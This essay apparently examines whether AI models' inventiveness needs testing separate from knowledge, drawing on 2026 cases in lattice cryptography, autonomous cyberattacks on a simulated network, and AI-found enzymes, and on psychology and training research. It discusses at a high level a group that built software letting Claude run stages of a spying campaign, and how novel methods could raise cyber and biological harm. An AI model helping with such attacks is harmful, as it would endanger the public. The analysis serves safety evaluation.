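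Six days after the Fourier result, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on discoveries by an internal Claude model. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and some problems about lattices with hundreds of dimensions appear extremely hard. Cryptographers use these problems to build codes that should withstand quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026). The proofs are machine-checked, so the attack is a real mathematical discovery.

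The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. As an illustration, for a problem of size 1,000, a polynomial method might take 1,000³ = 10^9 steps, a quasi-polynomial one 2^100 ≈ 10^30, and an exponential one 2^1,000 ≈ 10^301. A method can therefore be a major theoretical advance and still be far too slow to use.

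The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main US lattice standards. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. On 3 December, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

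The discovery probably would not have met the thresholds set by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity requires either working exploits in many real systems or an attack that the model both devises and carries out, and a theorem is neither. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much expected harm a model adds, which is small at present because the algorithm leaves the standards intact and needs a quantum computer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's framework for regulators come closest because they mention novelty, either below the top level or as one factor in cyber risk, but both seem to have been written for attacks on computer systems.

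This gap matters because a mathematical weakness in a standard could affect every product that uses it. A flaw in one program usually affects only its users, and its maker can often fix it within weeks, but replacing a cryptographic standard takes years. A threshold that requires a working exploit would miss a discovery like this when defenders most need to hear about it. Anthropic published this work and outside experts assessed it quickly, but neither step depended on a capability threshold.

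### New flaws and new techniques

In cybersecurity, a published threshold did cover the ability in advance. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had already suspected the model might reach the Critical level and had delayed parts of its development to strengthen protections. Astra was the first model the company placed at that level.

OpenAI first tested Astra on known flaws. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working exploits for public flaws. On a set of 20 more recent, serious flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, it succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. The most important evidence came from the expert-led sessions, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and combined them into working attacks.

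Someone can find a new flaw without inventing a new technique. A proofreader may use an old technique, careful reading, to find a misprint that every earlier reader of a book had missed. A proofreader who invented a way to detect a whole class of errors that nobody had known how to look for would have a new technique, and could use it on every other book.

OpenAI's evidence clearly shows that Astra found new flaws. The company's summary on 1 September described a model that can find unknown flaws and "develop ways to exploit them". Two days later, in *Safety overview* (2026), the company wrote "develop new ways to exploit them". The added "new" could mean that Astra invented new techniques, but an exploit for an unknown flaw is always new in the narrow sense that nobody has written it before. OpenAI did not need to settle whether the techniques were new, since new flaws alone can be enough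 for the Critical level.

Defenders need to know whether a model's attacks use new techniques. If a model uses known techniques to find a thousand flaws, software makers can use similar models to look for the same flaws and fix them. A new technique may work on programs that defenders have already searched, and fixing the flaw that revealed it may leave many others open. Testers could ask specialists to compare each of a model's attacks with public catalogues of techniques and report how many match no listed technique. Many new techniques probably begin as unusual combinations of known steps, so testers would have to decide how to count those.

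Outside evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, which reported on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had not planted any way into the network, so the models had no intended route to find, and it described some of their work as original security research.

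The conditions still favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. The result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, as the institute concluded. It also shows that a test can reveal inventiveness if it accepts any route to the goal, unlike ExploitGym, which gives credit only for the intended flaw. But "original research" could again mean finding new flaws, inventing new techniques or both.

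### A disputed enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The search took almost 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not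 trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

These facts have several possible explanations, and a safety tester would draw a different conclusion from each. The agents may have found the system independently, which would be evidence of inventiveness because the discovery was new to Claude, even though people had made it first. Anthropic's staff may have pointed the agents towards a promising area without knowing about the Copenhagen work. If that guidance was close, the result would be evidence of useful assistance. Or information could have leaked to the model in some way that nobody has identified, in which case the result would be evidence of neither.

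The usual way to check whether an idea is new is to search the published literature, but that could not have found unpublished work. Gupta and Pruthi's experts had a similar problem with research proposals, though the earlier papers existed for them to find. Evolution had already made the enzymes, so the agents discovered them rather than designed them. The standard definition of creativity requires usefulness as well as novelty, and only laboratory work could show whether the enzymes were useful.

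The discovery would not have crossed any company's biology threshold, nor should it have, because an enzyme with no known function is not a threat. It is more relevant to testing, because OpenAI's four design tests have a model predict measurements, and none of them would measure how well hundreds of agents can search natural DNA for something unfamiliar.

Mathematicians had a similar dispute that month. OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises the company's account, which says that the successful group of about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Alpöge, publicly questioned whether their private sessions with an OpenAI coding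 tool had informed the company's work.

Both teams also relied heavily on a strategy by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. That strategy departed radically from the methods most people were using, so the boldest idea in this case may have come from people. A written proof can also be a poor basis for judging a model's originality, because its argument may differ from the one in the formal proof. Torres cites a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not correspond to its written one.

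### The attempts that go unreported

Companies announce successes but seldom publish a full list of failures. A few studies do report how many problems a system tried. *Who verifies the verifier?* describes one in which a Google DeepMind agent wrote proofs in Lean and used Lean's error messages to correct them. The agent tried open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The table compares it with AlphaEvolve, whose results are taken from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

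| System and goal | Problems tried | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve: improve the best known solution | 67 | 23 | 34% |
| Proof agent: settle an open Erdős problem | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Proof agent: prove an open conjecture about number sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |

The systems' different goals explain much of the gap in their success rates. AlphaEvolve's improvements were small, while the proof agent had to solve each problem completely. AlphaEvolve also matched the existing record on 36 problems and fell short on the other eight. If the researchers had published only the successes, readers would have seen 23 new records and nine solved Erdős problems, and could not have known that AlphaEvolve succeeded about 13 times as often.

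The choice of problems is another source of bias. The mathematician Thomas Bloom told Physics World that AI seems to do much better at certain types of mathematics than others. Some famous successes also reveal little about a model's ideas. A counterexample, for instance, can refute a general claim without explaining why it fails. When an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg called it "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do". He distinguished it from a proof, in comments quoted by The Week in *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*.

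The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that people could reasonably suspect that the problems AI solved earlier happened to suit it, but that they had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. The Clay Institute's list of seven problems also dates from 2000, so nobody could have chosen them to suit language models. Six were open at the start of 2026, and AI had helped to solve at least two of those by the end of November, though this is a small sample.

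A low success rate is not necessarily reassuring. The proof agent reportedly cost a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 each, attempting all 353 Erdős problems would cost about $106,000, or $11,800 for each one solved. The failures did little harm because the checker rejected them automatically. If checking each answer also required a $10,000 laboratory experiment, each success would cost about $400,000. The same success rate could therefore be high enough for an attacker who can test ideas on a computer but far too low for one who needs a laboratory.

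The public record may also leave out successes, particularly dangerous ones. OpenAI withheld the details of its test of new biological threats, and security researchers usually keep a flaw private until the product's maker has fixed it. Readers of published cases could therefore overestimate how reliably models invent things in mathematics and underestimate what they have found in more dangerous fields. Medical researchers reduce a similar bias by registering trials before they begin. AI developers could do the same for harmless problems by publishing in advance what a model will attempt, how much computing it may use and what will count as success, then reporting every result.

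## Whether inventiveness is separate from knowledge and skill

As language models have become more knowledgeable, they have also begun to make discoveries. Inventiveness needs separate tests only if it varies at least partly independently of the knowledge that developers already test. In people, intelligence and creativity are fairly weakly linked. Across language models, creativity follows knowledge more closely, but training can raise one and lower the other.

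### What a correlation would mean for testing

Suppose two models both score 70 on a biology knowledge test, but one scores 40 for originality and the other 65. A developer who ran only the knowledge test would treat them alike. How often models with equal knowledge differ this much in originality depends on the correlation between the two scores across all models. If both scores follow a bell curve and originality has a standard deviation of 15, about 23% of pairs with equal knowledge would differ by at least 25 points in originality at a correlation of 0.2, but fewer than 1% would at a correlation of 0.9.

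Suppose the developer, to save money, tests originality only in models that rank in the top tenth for knowledge. If the correlation between knowledge and originality is 0.2, it would catch about 17% of the models in the top tenth for originality, compared with 10% if it chose models at random. Even with a correlation of 0.9, it would catch only about 69%.

Random scoring errors make two abilities look more separate than they are. If the true correlation between knowledge and originality is 0.9, but the knowledge test has a reliability of 0.9 and the originality test only 0.5 (where 1 means no random error), the measured correlation will be about 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.60. Originality is hard to score, so published correlations between the two are probably too low.

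### Intelligence and creativity in people

*The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people. It found an overall correlation of 0.25 between the two abilities, which means that one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. A 2005 meta-analysis had found 0.17, and Gerwig and colleagues attribute the increase to corrections for measurement error. The correlation rose to between 0.31 and 0.37 when researchers used test-like conditions, asked for creative answers and scored originality. It did not depend on whether the intelligence test measured reasoning or knowledge.

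*A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) reports that some studies with a broader set of tests found correlations of 0.40 to 0.51 between creativity and intelligence. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) found a weaker correlation, 0.16, between intelligence and real creative achievements across 30 studies, though it was stronger for science than for the arts. Achievement also depends on opportunity and persistence, which is probably part of the reason its correlation with intelligence is weaker.

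A low correlation between scores on intelligence and divergent thinking tests doesn't settle whether the tests measure one ability or two. Warne, Golightly and Black (2022), in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, gave people both kinds of test and compared the results with nine preregistered theories of how the scores are related. None of the theories fitted well.

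Psychologists also disagree about whether intelligence helps creativity only up to a threshold, often put at an IQ of 120. If something similar were true of language models, knowledge tests would stop giving useful warnings just as models became highly capable. Many researchers credit the idea to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, but Weiss and colleagues explain that he actually proposed that high intelligence is almost necessary for creativity but doesn't guarantee it. A graph of his claim would show a triangle of points, with few creative people at low intelligence and a wide spread of creativity at high intelligence, whereas the threshold claim predicts a line that rises and then flattens.

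Weiss and colleagues used three statistical methods to look for a threshold in groups of 456 and 438 people. They found none and recommended abandoning the idea. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, had found thresholds in 568 Chinese children, at an IQ of about 109 for the number and variety of ideas and 117 for originality.

The largest recent study, *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026), tested 9,358 students in Hong Kong and leaves the dispute open. Chiang and colleagues found no change at an IQ of 120 in the relationship between IQ and the number of ideas students produced, but a possible change near 102. Below 102, ten extra IQ points went with about one more idea per student, and above it with only about 0.3 more. A significance test supported the break, but a model with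 the break did only slightly better than a straight line after a penalty for complexity. The students' average IQ was 120, so relatively few were below 102, and the study counted ideas without scoring their originality.

Guilford's version has clearer consequences for safety testing than the threshold does. If it held for models, a low knowledge score would be good evidence that a model could not invent much, but a high score would not show whether a model was inventive.

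### Whether language models' scores rise together

Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how much of the variation in test-takers' scores a single underlying factor could explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. So a model that does well on one of these benchmarks is very likely to do well on the others. In human intelligence tests, one factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the variation, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

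This may reflect the history of the field as much as the nature of the models. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, and that developers train them on much of the same text. The pattern may also be weakening. One factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024, when developers began selling models specialised in reasoning. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to confirm a change.

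None of those benchmarks measures creativity, but *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks in six fields, including humour, storytelling and science. A single factor explained 81.5% of the variation across the six fields. The overall creativity score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with a broad test of knowledge (among the 57 models with scores on both) and 0.55 with letter puzzles that require reasoning with unfamiliar alphabets.

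These correlations are much higher than those in people, but well below 0.9. With a correlation of about 0.6, the developer in the earlier example would catch roughly 40% of the most creative models by testing only the most knowledgeable tenth. The single creativity factor also remained after Beaty and colleagues statistically removed the part that the letter puzzles could explain, so creativity in these models does not seem to be just reasoning.

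The correlation is probably lower among the leading models, which matter most to safety testers. Beaty and colleagues included models of widely varying size and ability, which tends to raise a correlation. If knowledge scores among leading models were half as spread out as in the full set, the same underlying relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.37 instead of 0.62. Rankings at the top also differed somewhat between fields, and the model that came first in creative problem solving was not in the top five in any other field.

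Beaty and colleagues report that telling 18 models to "be creative" raised their scores about four times as much as turning on extended reasoning did in ten others. They offer this as further evidence that they had measured something distinct. It is less convincing, because the scores in that experiment measured novelty and variety, which a request for creativity would be expected to raise. The tasks also leave out what Boden calls transformation, which Beaty and colleagues list as a limitation.

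### Changing one ability inside a model

Comparisons across models can't show whether a developer could change a model's inventiveness without changing its knowledge. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to do this directly in six small models by adjusting their parameters, or weights. They gave each model pairs of contrasting instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and estimated how much each weight contributed to processing each kind of instruction. They then enlarged the weights that ranked as important for the creative instructions but not for the others.

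The method improved divergent thinking. It raised scores on the noun-listing test by up to 14 percentile points, and 720 human raters found the altered models' answers to two other tasks more original on average. But the models' suggested uses for objects became less useful, and their accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by about three percentage points.

Schapiro and colleagues then tried to protect the models' knowledge by not changing any weight that was also important for answering a sample of 20 MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of weights they changed, but accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. They concluded that the weights behind divergent thinking and factual reasoning are hard to separate.

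That conclusion may depend on how they chose the weights, as they acknowledge, and 20 questions are a small sample of a test that covers dozens of subjects. Even if the conclusion is correct, a knowledge test can miss a change in originality, because two abilities can rely on the same weights and still move in opposite directions. Here originality rose while knowledge fell, so a developer who tracked only MMLU would have seen the altered models get slightly worse.

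D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, instead changed what a model knew, to test whether it would have fresher ideas about a subject it had never studied. They trained a model with about one billion parameters on text with a single topic filtered out. For models with seven billion parameters, they saved compute by giving the models extra training on filtered text, which made them gradually forget the topic. A much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then developed each idea into a proposal, and another model scored the proposals.

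The ignorant small model's ideas about dental hygiene scored higher for novelty but lower for feasibility than those of an ordinary model of the same size. It suggested a "tongue stone" that the user pushes around with their tongue to clean their teeth, while the ordinary model tended to suggest things like Bluetooth toothbrushes. After Gemini developed the ideas, the gap in feasibility disappeared but the lead in novelty remained. The larger models' ideas also became more novel when the models lost knowledge of dental hygiene, vaccination or neuroevolution, a specialised branch of machine learning. Telling a model to pretend it knew nothing about the topic didn't work nearly as well.

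Ignorance no longer helped when the topic was too hard for the model. The one-billion-parameter model gained nothing from it on neuroevolution, and the seven-billion-parameter model gained nothing from it on backpropagation, the method developers use to train neural networks. D'Ambrosio and colleagues conclude that a newcomer must be generally capable to benefit from not knowing a field. If so, inventiveness may depend on general ability, while specialist knowledge sometimes hinders it.

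The evidence for this is thin. A language model did all the scoring, and nobody tested the idea of a tongue stone by building one. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out AI-generated ideas, the ideas lost their lead in novelty over human ideas. The models trained to forget also had more training than usual, which may have changed their answers in other ways. But if the result held for larger models, it would matter for a common safety measure, removing models' knowledge of dangerous subjects. Removing that knowledge should make a model much less useful to an attacker, but it might not make the model's ideas more conventional, and a second model could supply what is missing.

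### What post-training does to variety

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further (post-training) to follow instructions and behave well. Post-training seems to be the stage where a model's knowledge and the variety of its output most often change independently of each other.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared a Llama 3.1 base model with four versions post-trained in different ways. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model spread its answers fairly evenly, while the others strongly favoured 7. The models also played games against an opponent that could see how likely each move was. In hide and seek, the large base model escaped 75.5% of the time and Meta's own post-trained version 31%. A player who chose at random would escape about 85% of the time.

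In a small poetry contest, human judges rated the base model's poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. People's general preferences matched pleasantness better than originality. Developers often use such preferences in post-training, which may explain the loss of originality after it. Across these models, those with higher scores on standard benchmarks tended to do worse on the tasks that required unpredictability.

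This can be consistent with the positive correlation that Beaty and colleagues found across models. A newer, larger model may beat an older one on both knowledge and creativity, even if post-training makes each of them more accurate and less varied. In that case, a developer who relied on the correlation would expect post-training to increase originality when it actually reduces it.

Unpredictability is only a small part of invention, and a program that picks random numbers does perfectly on the first task. Still, the result affects which version of a model to test. A helpful-only model has presumably had much of the post-training, so its ideas may be less varied than the base model's. Few outsiders can use the leading companies' base models, but anyone can download some open base models.

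### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

Post-training now often includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

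Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of a given number of attempts succeeded. Trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better when both had dozens or hundreds.

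| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt, problem A | 5% | 60% |
| Success rate per attempt, problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average chance of success, 1 attempt | 3.5% | 30% |
| Average chance of success, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

The training has made the model look about nine times better on an ordinary test, but the model can no longer solve problem B. The base model would be more useful to someone who needs only one good idea and can make many attempts.

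Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) replied that a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and that reinforcement learning makes this less common and promotes sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by reading their base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved on one mathematics test. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems, which is reassuring about their method, but the problems were school mathematics.

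Other researchers have looked for conditions under which training does enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why it usually doesn't. The standard method compares the score of each attempt at a problem with the average for all attempts at that problem. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. Cai and colleagues therefore gave their models worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the models' ability before each of three rounds of training. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

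The new ideas may have come from the worked solutions, though. This would fit another finding by Yue and colleagues, that a model can gain new ways of reasoning by learning from a stronger model's answers.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does create new abilities, because a model that gets better at simple steps can combine them into solutions it could not reach before. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a billion attempts. If training raised its success rate on each step to 90%, it would complete the proof in about 4% of attempts. The individual steps are not new, but for practical purposes the model has gained the ability to produce the proof, which would be combination in Boden's terms.

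Some of the lost variety may be recoverable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a small base model write solutions to 120 competition problems and replaced its choice of token only where a trained version would most likely have chosen a different one. Replacing about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the base model with these token replacements solved 67.5% of the problems, and the trained model solved 61.4%. So a small intervention can greatly improve a base model's accuracy while keeping much of its variety.

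Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters and from problems with known answers. The systems that made the discoveries of 2026 are presumably much larger and have had far more reinforcement learning. Their results rule out the most pessimistic reading, that models trained this way cannot produce anything that nobody has produced before. But nobody outside the companies can check how often the base models would have found the same results.

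### Whether general tests can give a warning

There is a good case for using a model's general ability as a warning sign of inventiveness. Across the 57 models scored on both knowledge and creativity, the more knowledgeable ones tended to be more creative, and small models could not make use of a fresh perspective on hard topics. The most striking inventions have also come from the most capable models of their time. A developer whose model is weak at biology, programming and reasoning can be fairly confident that it won't invent a dangerous method, regardless of its score on a creativity test that involves listing nouns.

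This kind of warning is most useful before a model becomes capable, and the leading models are past that point. They already score far above experts in virology, so further gains on the same test would be little evidence of whether the models' ideas were improving too. As a benchmark's top scores approach 100%, it also stops distinguishing between models.

The correlation also holds only for the kinds of training used on the models in the sample. If a company began to reward unusual solutions in post-training, originality could rise while knowledge scores stayed the same. Developers have commercial reasons to try this, because customers want new drugs and materials and are unlikely to want the same ideas as everyone else. A model could also learn more facts but give more uniform answers, and its higher knowledge score would then cause a false alarm about its inventiveness.

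Developers could measure how much inventiveness differs from knowledge and skill by testing the same model at several stages, for example as a base model, after it learns to follow instructions and after reinforcement learning. They already have these versions, and they could use harmless tasks. If originality and knowledge rose and fell together at every stage, a test of one could reasonably replace a test of the other. The results of West and Potts suggest that the two would not move together, at least for variety. Developers would need to repeat the comparison whenever they changed their training methods.

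Testers should also ask why a model's knowledge score is low. A low score is reassuring if the model is weak at everything. If its developer deliberately removed one dangerous subject from an otherwise strong model, the score shows that the removal worked, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model could suggest to someone who already knows the subject.

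## How much severe harm depends on new methods

Overlooking a model's ability to invent new methods matters most if such methods make severe harm more likely or worse. Attackers have mostly not needed them. Many computer break-ins, for example, exploit flaws that an available update would have fixed. Natural diseases have killed tens of millions of people, so a pathogen doesn't have to be invented to cause severe harm. But defenders prepare mainly for threats they have seen, and past attacks are a poor guide to how bad an unprecedented one could be.

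### New and old flaws in cyberattacks

Cybersecurity has the best records of what attackers use. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of cases and by abusing login details in 13%. They often didn't need an unknown flaw, because organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack. The median fix took 43 days. In Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), Phyllis Lee of the Center for Internet Security says that attackers "continue to prioritize the most reliable paths to compromise".

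Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws whose first known attack came in the first half of 2026. About 116 of them (23%) were attacked on or before the day they became public. The rest were already public before the first known attack. The true share attacked by the day of disclosure is probably higher, because the count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

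An advisory from US agencies and partners in four other countries seems to suggest the opposite. CISA's *2023 Top Routinely Exploited Vulnerabilities* reports that attackers used more zero-days against company networks in 2023 than in 2022. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the advisory's finding that most of the year's most frequently exploited flaws were first exploited as zero-days, up from fewer than half the year before.

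Both findings can be true, because a flaw that starts as one group's secret can later become a standard tool for many attackers. A new method may therefore do most of its damage after it becomes public. As an invented example, suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws, 25 of which start as secrets. Each of those 25 is used in 10 attacks while it is secret and 390 after it becomes public. Each of the other 75 is used in 50 attacks. Of the 13,750 attacks in total, only 250 (2%) used a flaw that was still secret, but 10,000 (73%) used a flaw that had started as a secret.

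The 2023 advisory also says that zero-days let attackers reach higher-priority targets. This makes sense because an organisation that installs updates within a day is much less vulnerable to known flaws than one that takes six weeks, but both are exposed to unknown ones. New flaws therefore matter most against the best-defended targets, which may include those where a break-in would do the most harm.

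### Known techniques in new combinations

Attackers can exploit a new flaw with an old technique. So far, attacks involving AI show little sign of new techniques. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, concludes that AI has mostly sped up or scaled existing kinds of attack. Verizon found that less than 2.5% of the malware that attackers had developed with AI used techniques with at most one known precedent. The typical example used a technique already found in 55 known pieces of malware.

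In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and every action fitted an existing category. This is limited evidence that the attackers used no new methods, because the study selected accounts with enough detail to map onto the catalogue, and a broad category such as "develop capabilities" can include both ingenious and routine programs.

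Their most dangerous case also shows what such a catalogue can miss. A group behind a spying campaign used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated medium risk. It still got the maximum risk score of 100 because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of the attack and decide what to do next. The catalogue has no entry for that. In Boden's terms, the group had combined familiar parts in a new way, so an analyst who checked each part separately would have found nothing new.

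These findings may already be out of date. CGTN (2026) quotes Verizon as concluding that AI is "not yet unlocking these novel or rare attack surfaces" and warning that this could soon change. Verizon's data end in October 2025, almost a year before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which is far better at attacking software than the models of that time. However, of the 1,061 flaws Garrity identified that people had found with AI's help, attackers were known to have exploited only 14, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all flaws.

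### Why biological weapons programmes fell short

Biology has far fewer cases, but the main obstacle in them does not seem to have been a lack of original ideas. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) draws on historical research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and others. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and a trained virologist, but its lead scientist apparently misunderstood a basic point about one agent and could not complete a laboratory procedure for another, even with the instructions. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. Aum later killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent that chemists had discovered in the 1930s.

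Some of the missing skill is tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down. Sandbrink distinguishes between kinds that a model could supply, such as unwritten adjustments to a procedure, and kinds that it mostly could not, such as steady hands. Recent trials support the distinction. Carter Musheno's explainer for the think tank CSIS, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan as people with only the internet. But in another trial, where 153 people did laboratory work, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed a series of tasks.

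This is a good argument against worrying about a novice with a brilliant idea, but it is less convincing as a reason to think inventiveness doesn't matter, because people can also invent ways around practical obstacles. A model that found new ways around shortages of equipment, skill or staff could make an old weapon easier to produce. The historical record doesn't show how often that would have been enough for the groups that failed, since they had several problems at once.

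### More people or worse weapons

Sandbrink distinguishes two ways AI could increase biological risk. It could let more people cause harm that only a few can cause now, or it could raise the "ceiling of harm", the worst that anyone can do. In 2023, Sandbrink associated wider access mainly with language models, which explain and troubleshoot, and a higher ceiling with biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data. Together, they could let more people reach a higher ceiling. Anthropic's separate thresholds for known and new weapons follow a similar division.

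A new method could widen access by making a known agent easier to produce, or raise the ceiling by leading to a more dangerous agent. The usual assumption that new methods affect only the ceiling therefore leaves out part of the risk.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assesses how far design tools could raise the ceiling. The expert committee behind it found that AI added most at the stages of ideation and design, and that physical production remained a bottleneck. It looked at three applications:

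- **Toxins.** Tools could already design them, but the harm would probably be local.
- **Changes to existing pathogens.** Tools might predict a few relevant features, but there was too little data to model how those features interact.
- **Entirely new viruses.** No tool could design one. The committee thought that gaining this ability would raise the risk of an epidemic more than any other advance from AI.

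The committee's finding on new viruses is partly out of date. Musheno describes an experiment in which researchers used models trained on genomes to generate thousands of candidate viruses that infect only bacteria. They made nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. This shows that a model can produce a working design for a whole virus, which the committee had thought out of reach. However, the researchers were experts with specially adapted models and a good laboratory, and a virus that infects only bacteria is no threat to people.

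The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. These designs are only predictions, and as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* points out, someone would have to make and test them to find out whether they had any practical use.

A new design could also get past defences that rely on recognising known threats. Companies that make DNA to order commonly compare requests with the sequences of known dangerous agents, and export controls use lists of named organisms. Sandbrink expects design tools to make both less reliable, because a harmful design might not resemble anything on the lists. Checks that predict what a sequence would do could help, but these predictions are uncertain, which also limits designers.

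### When a rare new threat outweighs common ones

Comparing the expected harm from known and new methods shows what the disagreement depends on. Expected deaths per year are the number of successful attacks per year (p) multiplied by the deaths in each (H). The numbers here are invented. Assume that the worst known method would kill 5 million people without any preparation, but vaccines, monitoring and plans prevent 80% of those deaths. Assume also that a new method, for which nobody has prepared, would kill 20 million.

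| Method | Successful attacks per year (p) | Deaths per attack (H) | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary known methods | 0.1 | 500 | 50 |
| Worst known method | 0.001 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| New method | 0.0001 | 20 million | 2,000 |

The new method contributes the most expected harm because it is 20 times as deadly as the worst known method but only a tenth as likely. In general, a new method contributes more than a known one when p(new) × H(new) > p(known) × H(known), where p is the method's probability and H is the harm it would cause.

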